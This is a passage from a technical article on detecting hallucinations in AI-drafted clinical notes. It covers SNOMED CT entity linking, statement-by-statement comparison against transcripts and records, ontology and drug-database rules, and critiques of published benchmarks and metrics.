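| Draft 6 | Chest clear on auscultation | Known present | Patient | Current | – |

The entry for amoxicillin in the transcript depends on two remarks, the suggestion and the retraction. Software that codes each remark separately would record the suggestion but not that the clinician withdrew it.

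### Finding a term and choosing its concept

Entity linking fills the concept column. The software finds a phrase, proposes candidate concepts, and chooses one or none. *SNO-PI* (Songsiritat, 2026) describes the system that led SNOMED International's public benchmark in October 2026 and measures what it loses at each step.

SNO-PI finds phrases by combining exact matches with SNOMED CT terms, phrases picked out by a trained tagger, and phrases that annotators had marked in earlier notes. This search is deliberately broad, and it captured about 94% of the reference phrases with the right boundaries.

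The system proposes candidate concepts using embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. A model called SapBERT, trained on medical synonyms, retrieves the ten concepts closest to the phrase. The right concept was among the ten for 97% of mentions, but for only 77% of mentions whose concept had no example in the training notes.

Several models then compare the phrase and its surrounding text with the ten candidates and an eleventh option, "none". Each candidate comes with its full name, two synonyms and its parent in the hierarchy. The system links the phrase only if the best candidate ranks above "none" and has a probability of at least 0.5. In testing, it correctly rejected 92% of the proposed phrases that annotators had not linked.

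Mistakes in choosing among candidates lower the system's score the most. Songsiritat estimates that a perfect choice would close about 63% of the gap between the system's score and a perfect one. A perfect list of candidates would then close another 12%, and perfect phrase-finding would close the remaining 25%.

### Four passes with thresholds

The fixed mapping procedure in Synthetic Hospital is simpler, and a team could copy it. Park and colleagues put the names of diagnoses and findings through four passes, each handling only the names that earlier passes had left without a code.

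1. **Exact match.** The software looks for the name among SNOMED CT's fully specified names and active synonyms. If several concepts share the name, it takes the one with the most similar display name.
2. **ICD-10 map.** For diagnoses only, it takes the ICD-10 code and follows a published map between the two terminologies to a SNOMED CT concept.
3. **Near-exact match.** It accepts a small difference in spelling if the similarity score is at least 0.95 for a diagnosis or 0.90 for a finding. For findings, it first removes numbers and units.
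4. **Embedding match.** It uses SapBERT to find the concept closest in meaning, and accepts it if the similarity is at least 0.70 for a diagnosis or 0.65 for a finding.

The procedure assigned codes to 88.0% of 9,623 diagnoses and 97.5% of 36,620 findings. These figures measure coverage, the share of names that received any code, right or wrong. Lowering the last threshold would raise coverage but also let in more wrong codes. An approximate code may be good enough for building a fictional patient, but a team checking real notes should set its thresholds on its own notes and leave doubtful phrases uncoded. It also has to save each number, such as the ramipril dose, before the third pass removes it.

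### The SNOMED CT Entity Linking Challenge

The main public test of entity linking is a competition that SNOMED International sponsored from December 2023 to March 2024. *SNOMED CT entity linking challenge* (Davidson, Hardman and colleagues, 2025) describes its data and results. Six annotators with clinical backgrounds marked 74,808 mentions of 6,624 concepts in the discharge summaries that Born and colleagues later relabelled. Competitors trained on 204 of the summaries, and the organisers kept the rest as a hidden test set.

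For each concept, the score takes the number of characters that both the software and the annotators linked to it and divides that by the number that either linked to it. It then averages the results over all concepts. If the annotators marked "CT head" and the software marked only "CT", the overlap is two characters out of seven, or 0.286. A rare concept counts as much as a common one, so the score is much stricter than the share of mentions that the software codes correctly.

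DrivenData, which hosted the competition, reports that the organisers' baseline scored 0.1794. The winning team, KIRI, scored 0.4202 with a dictionary. A competitor's post in the forum thread *Release of the top 3 scoring solutions* describes the same kind of method, in which the software learns which concept goes with each phrase in each section of a note, then looks for the same pairs in new notes. When Davidson and colleagues gave more weight to common concepts, KIRI's score rose to 0.619.

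Some of the remaining error comes from inconsistent labels. Pairs of annotators had an average agreement of 0.85, which Davidson and colleagues treat as the highest score that software could reach. For example, annotators linked "stable" and similar phrases to "Patient's condition stable" 206 times and to "Symptom not changed" 20 times. All three winning systems failed on every example of the second concept, and the text may not indicate which one an annotator would choose. Annotators also differed on what to label. Songsiritat found that they labeled every occurrence of the abbreviation "pcp" in 32 notes and none in 38.

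The test also covers findings, procedures and body structures but not drugs, so its scores don't measure how well a system codes the ramipril, amoxicillin or doxycycline in the example note. It ignores context too, linking both a denied finding and a relative's disease to the plain disease concept. A system can therefore get a perfect score while treating the mother's diabetes as the patient's.

### Dictionaries, embeddings and language models

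The three prize-winning systems used different methods but had similar results. *SNOBERT* (2024) describes the runner-up, which used two small language models to find phrases and match them to concepts, and scored 0.4194. The third team used generative models, the type behind chatbots, and scored 0.3777. All three did much worse on concepts that were missing from the training notes, where KIRI's score fell from 0.526 to 0.270. They also tended to fail on the same concepts, so a majority vote among them scored only 0.442. A second linker may therefore catch fewer of the first one's mistakes than a team would hope.

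Newer systems combine the methods. SNO-PI scored 0.5387 on the continuing benchmark, compared with 0.4582 for a reference system based on KIRI's approach. The hidden test set now has only about 20 notes, so small differences between systems mean little, but this gap is large. Adding a generative model, Qwen3-8B, to help choose among the candidates raised the score by only 0.0035.

Large general-purpose models miss many mentions when used alone. On Born and colleagues' relabelled version of the challenge data, Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 55% of mentions when it quoted phrases, and 68% of its output was correct. KIRI recovered 78%, and 77% of its output was correct. The comparison favours KIRI because Born and colleagues retrained it on notes labelled in the same style as the test, while the language models were given no examples of that style.

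In the Thai study, Tangchitnob and colleagues tested models on 200 outpatient notes, with drugs included, and scored finding a term separately from coding it. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an F1 of 73% for finding phrases with the right boundaries, but only 45% when it also had to link them to the right concept. Giving credit for closely related concepts raised the second figure to 55%. Having GPT-4.1 choose among the candidates, rather than taking the first, raised its F1 from 38.6% to 39.7% and the cost per document from 1.9 to 6.3 US cents. Newer models may do better, but the large drop between finding and linking agrees with Songsiritat's result that choosing the concept is the weakest step.

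Embedding search seems to work much better when someone has already isolated the term. Park, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Evaluation of SNOMED CT Automated Mapping Tool*, mapped lists of diagnoses and surgical procedures from nine Korean university hospitals. Their tool tries an exact match first, then an embedding search limited to the relevant kind of concept, such as disorders or procedures. The correct concept was among the first five results for 83% to 99% of terms, depending on the hospital and the list. The tool could also draw on earlier mappings, and a person expanded the abbreviations by hand. A linker working on a note has to resolve abbreviations by itself, and they can be ambiguous. "MS", for example, can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve.

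### How people compare with software

Clinicians also disagree about codes. *Exploring the consistency, quality and challenges in manual and automated coding* (Del-Pinto, Demetriou and colleagues, 2025) used diagnosis lists from 100 outpatient letters at an English rheumatology department. Two rheumatologists coded the entries, as did IMO's Concept Tagger, a commercial program. A panel then agreed on reference codes for 102 entries.

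| Result | Clinicians | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with the reference, all entries | 78% | 62% |
| Exact match, entries with one diagnosis | 88% | 77% |
| Exact match, entries with several diagnoses | 21% | 0% |
| Codes that the panel rated good or acceptable | 98% | 88% |

The low scores for entries with several diagnoses support splitting text before coding it, though there were few such entries. Many codes that didn't exactly match the reference were still acceptable, but distance in the hierarchy is only a rough guide to which mismatches are harmless. For example, a clinician coded "Mild colitis" as "Disorder of colon", one step from the reference, and the panel rejected it as too vague. The software coded the same entry as "Colitis", which was good.

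Some of the software's mistakes were serious. In an entry about narrowed coronary arteries, it interpreted "RAD" as reactive airway disease and wrongly recorded a lung condition for a heart patient.

The clinicians' results are probably too high, because the two who did the coding also sat on the panel. The program's results are old, since the study used the January 2017 release of SNOMED CT. Neither the clinicians nor the program had to find the diagnoses in running text, so the figures for both are likely to be higher than they would be for a full note.

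### How linking errors affect the check

A linking error can cause a false flag, which marks a correct statement as suspect. Suppose the patient says she has been "hacking away since Monday", and the linker does not link this to cough. The draft correctly records a cough, but the software finds no match in the transcript and flags the statement.

Linking errors can also hide real mistakes. If the linker ignores context, it codes both the mother's diabetes and the draft's "Type 2 diabetes" as plain diabetes, so the two appear to match. If it drops numbers, the different ramipril doses appear to match too. Missing a negation is worse, because "no known drug allergies" becomes "Allergy to drug", which subsumes "Allergy to penicillin". The software would then treat the patient's real allergy as support for the statement that she has none.

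Any phrase the linker misses goes unchecked. KIRI found 78% of mentions in Born and colleagues' data. At that rate, 11 statements in a 50-statement draft would not be checked.

The transcript needs linking as well, which adds false flags. If the linker finds 78% of mentions in each text and its misses are independent, it would find 61% of the draft's correct statements in both texts (0.78 × 0.78). It would find another 17% only in the draft and flag them falsely, and it would miss the remaining 22% in the draft. Real misses are not independent, because the linker may miss the same phrase in both texts. But patients and doctors often use different words for the same thing, so some false flags of this kind are inevitable.

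The software should therefore mark each phrase as flagged, checked without a flag, or not checked. If it shows only the flags, a reviewer will assume the 11 unchecked statements passed.

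## Comparing coded statements with the patient's record

Once software has coded both the transcript and the draft, it can check each statement in the draft against the transcript. It compares the concepts first, then the context, and then any values and dates.

### The steps and the verdicts

For each statement in the output, the software takes these steps:

1. Collect every source statement whose concept is the same, broader or narrower.
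2. Set aside those about a different person, but keep a pointer to them, because they may explain an error.
3. Compare the status, such as affirmed, denied, suspected, prescribed or stopped.
4. Compare the times. If the patient's condition or treatment changed, use the source statement that held at the time the output describes.
5. Convert values to the same unit and compare them.
6. Record a verdict, with pointers to both passages.

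The verdict is one of five:

- **Supported:** if the source is right, the output statement must be right too.
- **More specific than the source:** the source supports only a weaker version of the statement.
- **Contradicted:** the source and the output cannot both be right.
- **Not found:** nothing in the source settles the matter.
- **Not checkable:** the software could not make the comparison, for example because the linker found no concept for the phrase.

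A terminology server can compare the concepts using a FHIR operation called subsumes. HL7 gives the example of checking whether viral hepatitis (3738000) is a disorder of the liver (235856003). The server returns whether the codes are equivalent, the first subsumes the second, the second subsumes the first, or neither subsumes the other. If it cannot work out the relationship, it returns an error, which the software should record as "not checkable".

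Two unrelated concepts don't contradict each other, since a patient can have asthma and eczema, or even viral and bacterial pneumonia, at the same time. If the source mentions only one of them, the other is classified as "not found".

A long hospital record may support a statement in one place and contradict it in another, for example when a doctor suspects a disease on Monday and rules it out on Wednesday. The dates of the entries resolve many of these conflicts. When they don't, the software should show a human reviewer both passages instead of picking one.

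### Which way the inference runs

Viral pneumonia is a kind of pneumonia, so "viral pneumonia" in the source supports "pneumonia" in the output. If the source has only "pneumonia", it doesn't support "viral pneumonia", because the cause may be bacterial and a reader who trusts the word "viral" might withhold antibiotics.

A denial reverses the direction, so "no diabetes" supports "no type 2 diabetes" but not the other way round, because a patient without type 2 may have type 1. According to a page on negation in HL7's wiki, SNOMED International's technical guide has the same rule, swapping the two concepts in the subsumption test when a finding is "known absent".

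With one broad and one narrow concept there are eight combinations:

| Source | Output | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes | Diabetes | Supported |
| Diabetes | Type 2 diabetes | More specific than the source |
| No diabetes | No type 2 diabetes | Supported |
| No type 2 diabetes | No diabetes | More specific than the source |
| Type 2 diabetes | No diabetes | Contradicted |
| No diabetes | Type 2 diabetes | Contradicted |
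| Diabetes | No type 2 diabetes | Not found |
| No type 2 diabetes | Diabetes | Not found |

"No diabetes" belongs under "more specific" because it is a stronger claim than the source supports, although the label is awkward for a statement that uses the broader concept. Statements that overstate certainty belong there too. SNOMED CT has separate context values for suspected and confirmed findings, and a source with "suspected pneumonia" doesn't support a plain "pneumonia".

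All this holds only when both statements concern the same person. The mother's type 2 diabetes supports "family history of diabetes" but not "diabetes".

### Values and dates

Numbers need an exact comparison, because software that measures similarity rates "5 mg" and "50 mg" as almost the same. Converting units first lets 0.5 g match 500 mg. A missing value is treated like a missing detail in a concept. If the source says "ramipril 5 mg", it supports "ramipril" in the output, but a dose that appears only in the output is more specific than the source. Durations are easier to compare as dates, so "for three days" in a note from Thursday becomes a Monday start date.

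Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, describe a tool for reports on damaged medical devices that compares dates, identifiers and numbers exactly, and free text by similarity of meaning. It accepts 2024-11-03 and 03.11.2024 as the same date but flags an identifier that does not match. It detected over 83% of hallucinations in structured items and 72% of invented free text. Patient notes are probably harder to check because they often mention symptoms the patient denies and relatives' illnesses.

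### The example note, line by line

Applied to the telephone consultation, the steps give these verdicts:

| Draft | Closest statement in the transcript | Verdict | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cough for three days | Cough, 3 days | Supported | Concept, context and value all match |
| Type 2 diabetes | Mother has type 2 diabetes | Not found | A relative's disease neither supports nor contradicts the patient's own |
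| No known drug allergies | Allergy to penicillin | Contradicted | An affirmed narrow concept contradicts denial of the broad one |
| Ramipril 50 mg | Ramipril 5 mg daily | Contradicted | Same drug and time, different dose |
| Amoxicillin prescribed | Amoxicillin suggested, then retracted | Contradicted | Same drug, incompatible status |
| Chest clear on auscultation | None | Not found | No related concept in the transcript |

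The transcript doesn't rule out that the patient has diabetes as well as her mother, so a stronger verdict on the diabetes statement wouldn't be justified. Showing the reviewer the remark about the mother is also more useful than a stronger label, because it reveals how the mistake probably arose.

The chest examination gets the same verdict for a different reason. In a clinic, a doctor might listen to a patient's chest without describing it aloud, so the note could be correct. A doctor can't do this by telephone, so the software would need the visit type to treat the line as an invention.

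### Running the comparison backwards

None of these verdicts covers doxycycline, the drug the clinician actually prescribed, because the comparison starts from statements in the draft and the draft has none about it. To catch the omission, the software has to take each statement in the transcript and look for it in the draft.

The backward comparison finds the cough, ramipril with the wrong dose, and amoxicillin with the wrong status. It does not find the penicillin allergy, the mother's diabetes or the doxycycline. The amoxicillin line does not match doxycycline, because neither drug is a kind of the other. If the draft had "antibiotic prescribed" instead, the forward comparison would mark it as supported, and only the backward comparison would show that the drug's name was missing.

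Most of what people say in a consultation doesn't belong in the note, so a team has to decide which omissions to flag. New prescriptions, allergies and main diagnoses are obvious choices, but clinicians differ on the rest. In *Objectify, Don't Delete* (Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues, 2026), clinicians checked 40 reference notes from *ACI-BENCH* (2023), a public set of visit transcripts paired with notes. They could see the facts that a model had extracted from each transcript, and they judged that the notes wrongly left out 368 of the 2,062 facts, with at least one missing from every note. When another clinician relabelled ten of the notes, agreement on omissions was 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

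### Why "not found" does not mean false

Clinicians know things that are not in the record. In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) compared summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays with the other notes in their records. The doctors who wrote the original summaries had spoken to the patients and seen notes from other wards that are missing from the research database. Many of their statements therefore had no support in the available notes, but that is no reason to think they were wrong. The same problem arises when a patient is new to a hospital, because there may be almost no record to check against.

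VeriFact checks statements with a language model instead of SNOMED CT codes. It splits a summary into statements, retrieves up to 50 relevant facts from the record for each, and labels the statement "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Not Addressed". "Not Supported" covers both contradictions and partial support, while "Not Addressed" corresponds to "not found". For summaries written by a model, VeriFact's labels matched the clinicians' final labels on 92.7% of sentences and 88.8% of shorter single claims.

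Those figures are less reassuring for someone looking for errors, because most of the statements were supported. VeriFact was poor at distinguishing "Not Supported" from "Not Addressed", and in one of its best configurations it never assigned "Not Addressed" to a sentence from a model-written summary. Clinicians found the distinction hard too. Among single claims that at least one of three clinicians had labelled "Not Supported", agreement was only 34%. Some of that drop is inevitable, because selecting claims with at least one such label also selects for disagreement. Still, a team should expect reviewers to disagree about whether the record contradicts a statement or just doesn't mention it.

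The software may also fail to find a fact that is in the record. When Chung and colleagues let VeriFact retrieve more facts for each statement, some verdicts changed, usually towards the clinicians' answer, and the results were still improving at 50 facts. A search by code can cover the whole record, but it can't find facts that the linker missed.

A statement marked "supported" can still be wrong, because the record itself may be wrong. Doctors copy old notes forward, and a mistake that somebody later corrected can remain in an earlier document. Language models now add to the problem by writing notes that other models read. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) tested this on records from 300 hospital admissions. One model inserted a diagnosis that was absent from the record, worded as an unconfirmed possibility, and another then summarised the stay. The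 inserted diagnosis reached the summary in 24.6% of cases when it was one that commonly occurs alongside the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it was not.

The summaries nearly always kept the diagnosis as a possibility, which matched the record, so a comparison with the record would mark them as supported. A clinician who reviewed 24 of the cases judged only 14 of the inserted diagnoses to be unsupported, so the rates include some reasonable suspicions. But 7 of those 14 reached the summary, and the clinician thought 5 of the 7 were likely to cause unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. One precaution is to store who or what wrote each source statement, and not to count a model's earlier note as independent evidence for its later one.

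### How well existing systems do

The system in *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* is similar to the procedure above. It breaks the summary and the record into statements with four parts: a clinical entity, an attribute such as "diagnosis" or "prescription", a value and a time. It maps the entities to SNOMED CT, RxNorm or LOINC. But it matches statements by embedding similarity instead of subsumption. It pairs each summary statement with the most similar one in the record, even when the similarity is weak, and relies on later checks to reject bad pairs.

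These six checks look for opposite negation, different numbers, events in the wrong order, states that cannot coexist, treatments that a diagnosis implies, and important facts in the record that the summary omits. A statement that fails any check is "Not Supported".

The developers tested the system on 3,786 statements from 104 discharge summaries and report a precision of 89% and a recall of 82%. Both figures describe its "Supported" verdicts. For finding hallucinations, the flags matter more, and their accuracy can be worked out from the same results:

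| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported statements | 656 | 288 |
| Supported statements | 502 | 2,340 |

The system flagged 69% of the unsupported statements, and 57% of its flags were correct. Reviewers would see about three false alarms for every four real errors, and the system would miss 288 errors. Results could be worse in practice because clinicians had checked the extracted statements before the comparison.

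Other results from this study are hard to interpret. A quarter of the statements count as unsupported, yet two clinicians found 97 of the 104 summaries consistent with the record. The developers removed the checks one at a time and report that recall fell each time, dropping to 66% without the number check. But under their rule, removing a check can only let more statements pass as "Supported", so recall should have stayed the same or risen. Their ranking of the checks is therefore not a reliable guide to which ones a team could drop.

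Hypercube is a commercial system from the company Mendel that combines medical knowledge bases with symbolic reasoning. According to TechTarget's *Framework to help detect healthcare AI hallucinations*, Hypercube merges overlapping and conflicting entries in a record into one set of properties and events before any comparison begins.

Mendel (2024) announced the study *Faithfulness Hallucination Detection in Healthcare AI* with the University of Massachusetts Amherst. GPT-4o and Llama 3, both now old models, each summarised 50 medical notes. People counted 21 medical event errors, 44 reasoning errors and 2 chronology errors in GPT-4o's summaries, and 19, 26 and 1 respectively in Llama 3's.

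The number of reasoning errors is a concern because a comparison that checks concepts one at a time can miss them. In an example from VeriFact, a summary stated that a patient was intubated because of worsening septic shock, but the reason recorded in the notes was a procedure. If the record contains both the intubation and the septic shock, each concept has a match even though the causal link between them is wrong. To catch the error, the software would have to code that link as a separate statement.

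Clinical Trials Arena's *Hallucinations in AI-generated medical summaries remain a grave concern* reports that Hypercube flagged too many hallucinations but also found some that the experts had missed. Neither that article nor Mendel's announcement gives Hypercube's precision or recall. The researchers proposed using it for a first pass before expert review, partly because a trained clinician needed 92 minutes on average to label one summary.

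### Concept-overlap scores

Many evaluations skip the statement-by-statement comparison and give the whole note one score for the concepts it shares with a reference note. The best known of these scores is MEDCON, described in *ACI-BENCH*. Software finds UMLS concepts in both notes by matching strings, keeps those in relevant groups such as disorders, drugs and anatomy, and calculates the F1 score between the two sets. Researchers still use this method, for example on rewritten hospital notes in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026).

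A set of concepts does not show whether a finding is present or absent, who has it, when it occurred or what dose was given. Suppose the reference note is "Cough. No fever. No chest pain. Mother has type 2 diabetes." and a model writes "No cough. Fever and chest pain. Type 2 diabetes." Both notes contain the same four concepts, so precision, recall and F1 are all 100%, even though every statement in the model's note is wrong or unsupported.

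Gupta and colleagues at Suki, which sells AI note-writing software, planted 11 kinds of defect in the *ACI-BENCH* reference notes, one at a time. They measured how each defect changed the score on a simplified version of MEDCON that uses a list of medical words plus doses and laboratory values. The score never fell by more than 0.037 on a scale of 0 to 1. It did not change at all when they added an invented normal examination finding, much like "chest clear on auscultation", or wrote "history of" before a current problem. None of the 11 defects reversed a negation, so the experiment provides evidence of the general weakness but does not test that case.

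In the same test, a language model that checked for one kind of defect at a time located the planted errors with a median recall of 95%. Results depended heavily on which model was used. Gemini 2.5 Pro found all 40 invented examination findings, but a version of that check found none when it ran on GPT-4.1 or Qwen3-Next.

Scores based on similar wording or meaning do little better with negation. *Beyond Fluency* (2026) altered reports on spine MRI scans and found that reversing a negation lowered BERTScore, a common measure of similar meaning, by 6.6%, the same amount as harmless paraphrasing. *ReEvalMed* (2025) found that every score it tested was higher, on average, for reports with one serious error than for reports with clinically trivial errors, which had changed more of the text.

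An older remedy is to score negation separately. *Dr. Summarize* (2020), a study of summaries of medical conversations, calculated one F1 for the concepts and another for whether the summary had negated the right ones. The second score would detect the reversed note above, but not the wrong person or dose. It would also still average over the whole note, so if a note has 50 concepts and the software reverses only the penicillin allergy, 98% still have the right status.

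## Testing statements against ontology rules and medical knowledge

The ramipril dose in the draft contradicts the transcript, but software could have caught the error without the transcript. The usual maximum is 10 mg a day in Britain and 20 mg in the United States, so 50 mg is suspect for any patient. Similar tests look for a cancer stage that cannot follow from the findings, or a drug from a class the patient is allergic to. SNOMED CT supplies a few of the rules for these tests, and the rest come from coding manuals, staging tables, drug databases and medical knowledge graphs.

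### What the concept model rejects

Where SNOMED CT has no ready-made code, software can combine several codes into an expression, and the concept model limits the combinations. SNOMED International publishes the domain and range rules in a form that software can read, the Machine Readable Concept Model. Suppose the expression is a disorder with the morphology "fracture" and a finding site. A program tests the finding site in three steps:

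1. It checks that the attribute may apply to this kind of concept. A disorder may have a finding site.
2. It looks up the attribute's range. A finding site must be a body structure.
3. It asks a terminology server whether the value falls within that range.

If a language model gives ramipril as the finding site, the third step fails, because ramipril is a substance. If it gives the tibia (shin bone) for a patient who broke the femur (thigh bone), every step passes, because the tibia is a body structure too. The rules even allow "Fracture of femur" with the added finding site "tibia". A reasoner, the software that works out is-a links from definitions, would class this as both a fracture of the femur and a disorder of the tibia.

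Ontology rules help people who write new concepts. Park and colleagues built a mapping tool for Korean hospitals that offers terminologists only the attributes the rules permit, and violations of the modelling rules fell by 72%. That figure covers errors made by people, so it doesn't indicate how many hallucinations the rules would catch in AI output.

Checking codes against SNOMED CT's rules would probably catch few hallucinations in an ordinary note, because most codes there are ready-made concepts that already obey the rules. The test is more useful when software assembles expressions itself or fills in separate context fields. For example, if a linker put "femur" in the field for the person who has the disease, the range rule would reject it.

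### Why SNOMED CT can seldom prove a contradiction

To prove that two statements contradict each other, software needs a rule that they cannot both be true. An ontology often provides such a rule by declaring two classes disjoint, meaning that nothing can belong to both. SNOMED CT has no disjointness rules, and its logic has no "not". Its definitions can place one class under another, give a concept an attribute with a certain value, and join such conditions with "and". This simplicity lets a reasoner classify hundreds of thousands of concepts quickly.

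The drawback is that a new statement can lead to more conclusions but never to a contradiction. If a record lists both type 1 and type 2 diabetes, a doctor would suspect a mistake, but a reasoner would only conclude that the patient has two kinds of diabetes. Because "Known absent" is only another attribute value, a record could code diabetes as both known present and known absent on the same day without breaking any rule of SNOMED CT's logic. The "contradicted" verdicts in the comparison with the transcript depend on a rule that programmers add.

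The absence of a link proves nothing either, because SNOMED CT leaves out whatever is only sometimes true.

A team can add its own disjointness rules but has to write them carefully. For example, a patient can't have a fever and hypothermia at the same moment but can have one on Monday and the other on Tuesday, so the rule has to include the time.

### Rules from coding manuals and drug databases

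Most useful rules come from outside SNOMED CT, and each leaves gaps:

| Rule | Usual source | Combination it flags | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses that exclude each other | ICD-10 | Type 1 and type 2 diabetes together | Type 2 diabetes in a patient who has neither |
| Cancer staging | Staging manual | Distant spread with stage I | A wrong tumour size that fits the stage |
| Dose range | Drug database | Ramipril 50 mg daily | Ramipril 10 mg for a patient who takes 5 mg |
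| Drug and allergy | Drug database and allergy list | Amoxicillin with a penicillin allergy | The same drug when the allergy is missing from the list |
| Drug interaction | Drug database | Two drugs that together disturb heart rhythm | A harmless drug that the patient does not take |

The US version of ICD-10 has two kinds of exclusion notes. An Excludes1 note means that two codes should not normally appear together. An Excludes2 note means that a code doesn't cover another condition, but a patient may have both. Software should flag code pairs listed under Excludes1 and at most give a warning for those under Excludes2. Excludes1 has exceptions for conditions that are clearly unrelated, because it is a coding convention and not a medical rule.

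A dose rule needs more than the drug and the amount, because the safe range can depend on how often the patient takes the drug and on age, weight and kidney function. The draft gives only "50 mg", so the software would have to treat it as a single dose. It could still flag the dose, because 50 mg exceeds the daily maximum.

An established drug database is safer than a language model's memory for checking drug interactions. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparison on real patients' medication lists in which three established systems identified 280 clinically relevant interactions and GPT-4 identified 80. For QT prolongation, a dangerous change in heart rhythm, the counts were 85 and 8, and a prompt that asked specifically about this risk raised GPT-4's count only to 19. GPT-4 also gave different answers to identical questions.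 It is now an old model and newer ones may do much better, but a database also lets a team trace each flag to a rule.

### Amoxicillin and the penicillin allergy

A prescription names a product, such as amoxicillin capsules, while an allergy points to a substance. SNOMED CT keeps products and substances in separate branches, so software has to connect them before it can test for a conflict:

1. From the prescribed product, it follows the attribute "has active ingredient" to the substance amoxicillin.
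2. From "Allergy to penicillin", 91936005, it follows "causative agent" to the substance penicillin.
3. It asks a terminology server whether penicillin subsumes amoxicillin.
4. If so, it applies the rule that a patient who is allergic to a class of drugs should not receive a member of that class without review.

Amoxicillin is a penicillin, so the third step should return "yes". However, substance groupings can change between releases, so the team should confirm the path from amoxicillin up to penicillin in a SNOMED CT browser set to its own edition. The fourth step is a clinical rule that SNOMED CT does not contain. The hierarchy also does not cover reactions across drug classes. For example, some patients allergic to penicillin also react to certain cephalosporins, a related family of antibiotics, and detecting that conflict requires a separate table.

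In the example note, the source of the allergy list matters more than the hierarchy. The draft contains both "No known drug allergies" and "Amoxicillin prescribed", which are consistent with each other. If the software took the patient's allergies from the draft, one error would hide the other. The software has to take them from the transcript or the patient record.

A conflict doesn't prove that the model invented anything. If the clinician had prescribed amoxicillin, the note would be accurate and the prescription would be the problem. A reviewer should see the flag either way, but a team measuring hallucinations should count such cases separately.

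### Five layers in Hybrid-Code v2

Hybrid-Code v2 applies several of these rules to ICD-10 codes. A medical language model, BioMistral-7B, proposes codes for a hospital note, and a knowledge base adds the codes it associates with terms in the note. Yu then passes each candidate through five layers:

| Layer | Test | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The code exists in ICD-10 | Exact look-up |
| Evidence | The note contains support for it | Heuristic: similarity of meaning above a threshold |
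| Negation | The note does not deny it | Heuristic: phrases such as "ruled out" |
| Time | The condition is current | Heuristic: phrases such as "history of" |
| Exclusion | The code breaks no Excludes1 rule | Exact look-up |

The heuristic layers are rules of thumb and can fail. For example, the phrase "history of" doesn't always mean that a condition is in the past. In one of Yu's illustrations, "History of atrial fibrillation" should produce no code because the condition is in the past. In another, a woman with a "history of asthma" arrives with an acute attack, so the correct output includes asthma.

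The exclusion layer applies its formula exactly, so any error in the formula carries over to the results. Yu's formula rejects a code if the knowledge base contains another code that excludes it. Taken literally, this would block type 2 diabetes for every patient once type 1 was in the knowledge base. A working check has to look for the conflicting code among those assigned to the same patient.

On 5,000 cases from MIMIC-III, an older public set of hospital records, the system assigned no invalid codes. About 12% of its codes were valid but wrong, based on the lower of Yu's two precision figures, 88%. The reference codes are also inexact, because the original records used ICD-9 and only 24.3% of the official mappings to ICD-10 are exact. Precision was 93% on the cases that Yu describes as having only exact mappings, so some of the apparent errors probably come from the conversion.

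Yu is the study's only author, and several of the results cannot be right. Yu reports that 90% of GPT-4's codes were correct and 18% did not exist, which adds up to 108%. Yu also reports that 8% of Hybrid-Code's output was invalid when the negation layer was switched off, although the format layer was still on and should have rejected every invalid code. The finding of zero invalid codes is believable because it follows from the design. The comparisons with other models and the estimates of what each layer adds are not reliable.

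The system's knowledge base also covers only 1,500 of about 78,000 codes. Software added 500 of those 1,500 by learning from clinical text, and rules learned this way can introduce errors. In a manual audit of 200 links between terms and codes from that expansion, 82% were fully correct and 7% were in the wrong category.

### Separate gates for synthetic cancer records

The oncology study by Challa and colleagues separated the effects of three tests. GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B and ClinicalCamel-70B wrote 512 fictional lung cancer records. Each record had to include a TNM stage, where T describes the tumour, N the nearby lymph nodes and M distant spread. A fixed table in the American Joint Committee on Cancer manual converts these three values into an overall stage. For example, M1, which means distant spread is present, always gives stage IV.

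| Test, in order | Requirement | Records rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | Every required field is present | 148 |
| Ontology coverage | The text contains at least one SNOMED CT concept | 24 |
| Staging logic | The stage agrees with T, N and M | 0 |

The remaining 340 records passed. The zero for staging covers only records that had already passed the schema test, so it does not mean that every model staged cancer correctly. All 148 schema failures came from ClinicalCamel, and the published pass rates imply that about 117 of those records also failed the staging test. If the staging test had come first, it would have rejected those 117 and left only about 31 for the schema test. The staging test also rejected records that gave T, N and M but no overall stage, so some of the 117 may have had a missing stage rather than an impossible one.

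The number of flags from each test therefore depends on the order in which the tests run. Running every test on every record shows more clearly what each one finds. Challa and colleagues also applied a fuller set of staging rules to the records with complete fields and found no impossible stages, so on this task there was nothing for the rules to catch in the other two models' output.

Ontology coverage is a weak test because a record needs only one recognised concept to pass. Every ClinicalCamel record passed, including the 148 with missing fields. The draft from the telephone consultation would also pass, since "cough" is a SNOMED CT concept. The records admitted by the gate contained about 30 SNOMED CT terms per 100 words whether it was strict or lenient, which shows that a model produces medical vocabulary easily.

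Challa and colleagues' staging test can also miss errors because it reads only the coded fields. They give the example of a note that assigns N0, meaning no cancer in the lymph nodes, to a patient with cancer in the lymph nodes of the central chest. If the overall stage agreed with N0, the record would pass, and finding the mistake would require comparing the codes with the narrative.

Passing the gate also did not make the records noticeably better for training. Challa and colleagues trained copies of the same model on gated and ungated records, then tested them on 737 real lung cancer reports. For T, N and M alike, no copy was more accurate than always guessing the most common category. On a broader set of 3,161 reports covering other cancers, all the copies beat that baseline for T by a wide margin, including the one trained on ungated records. Each copy was trained only once, so small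 differences between them mean little. The experiment also measures how useful the records are for training, which might not change even if a gate removed many false statements.

### Checking claims against a knowledge graph

Rules cover specific hazards, but a model's answer may contain any medical claim. A knowledge graph stores facts as pairs of concepts joined by a named relation, such as "ibuprofen – may cause – stomach bleeding". Software can turn a claim into the same form and look for it in the graph. This method suits general statements and advice, but it could check almost nothing in the telephone note, because every line is about one patient and no graph records whether she has diabetes.

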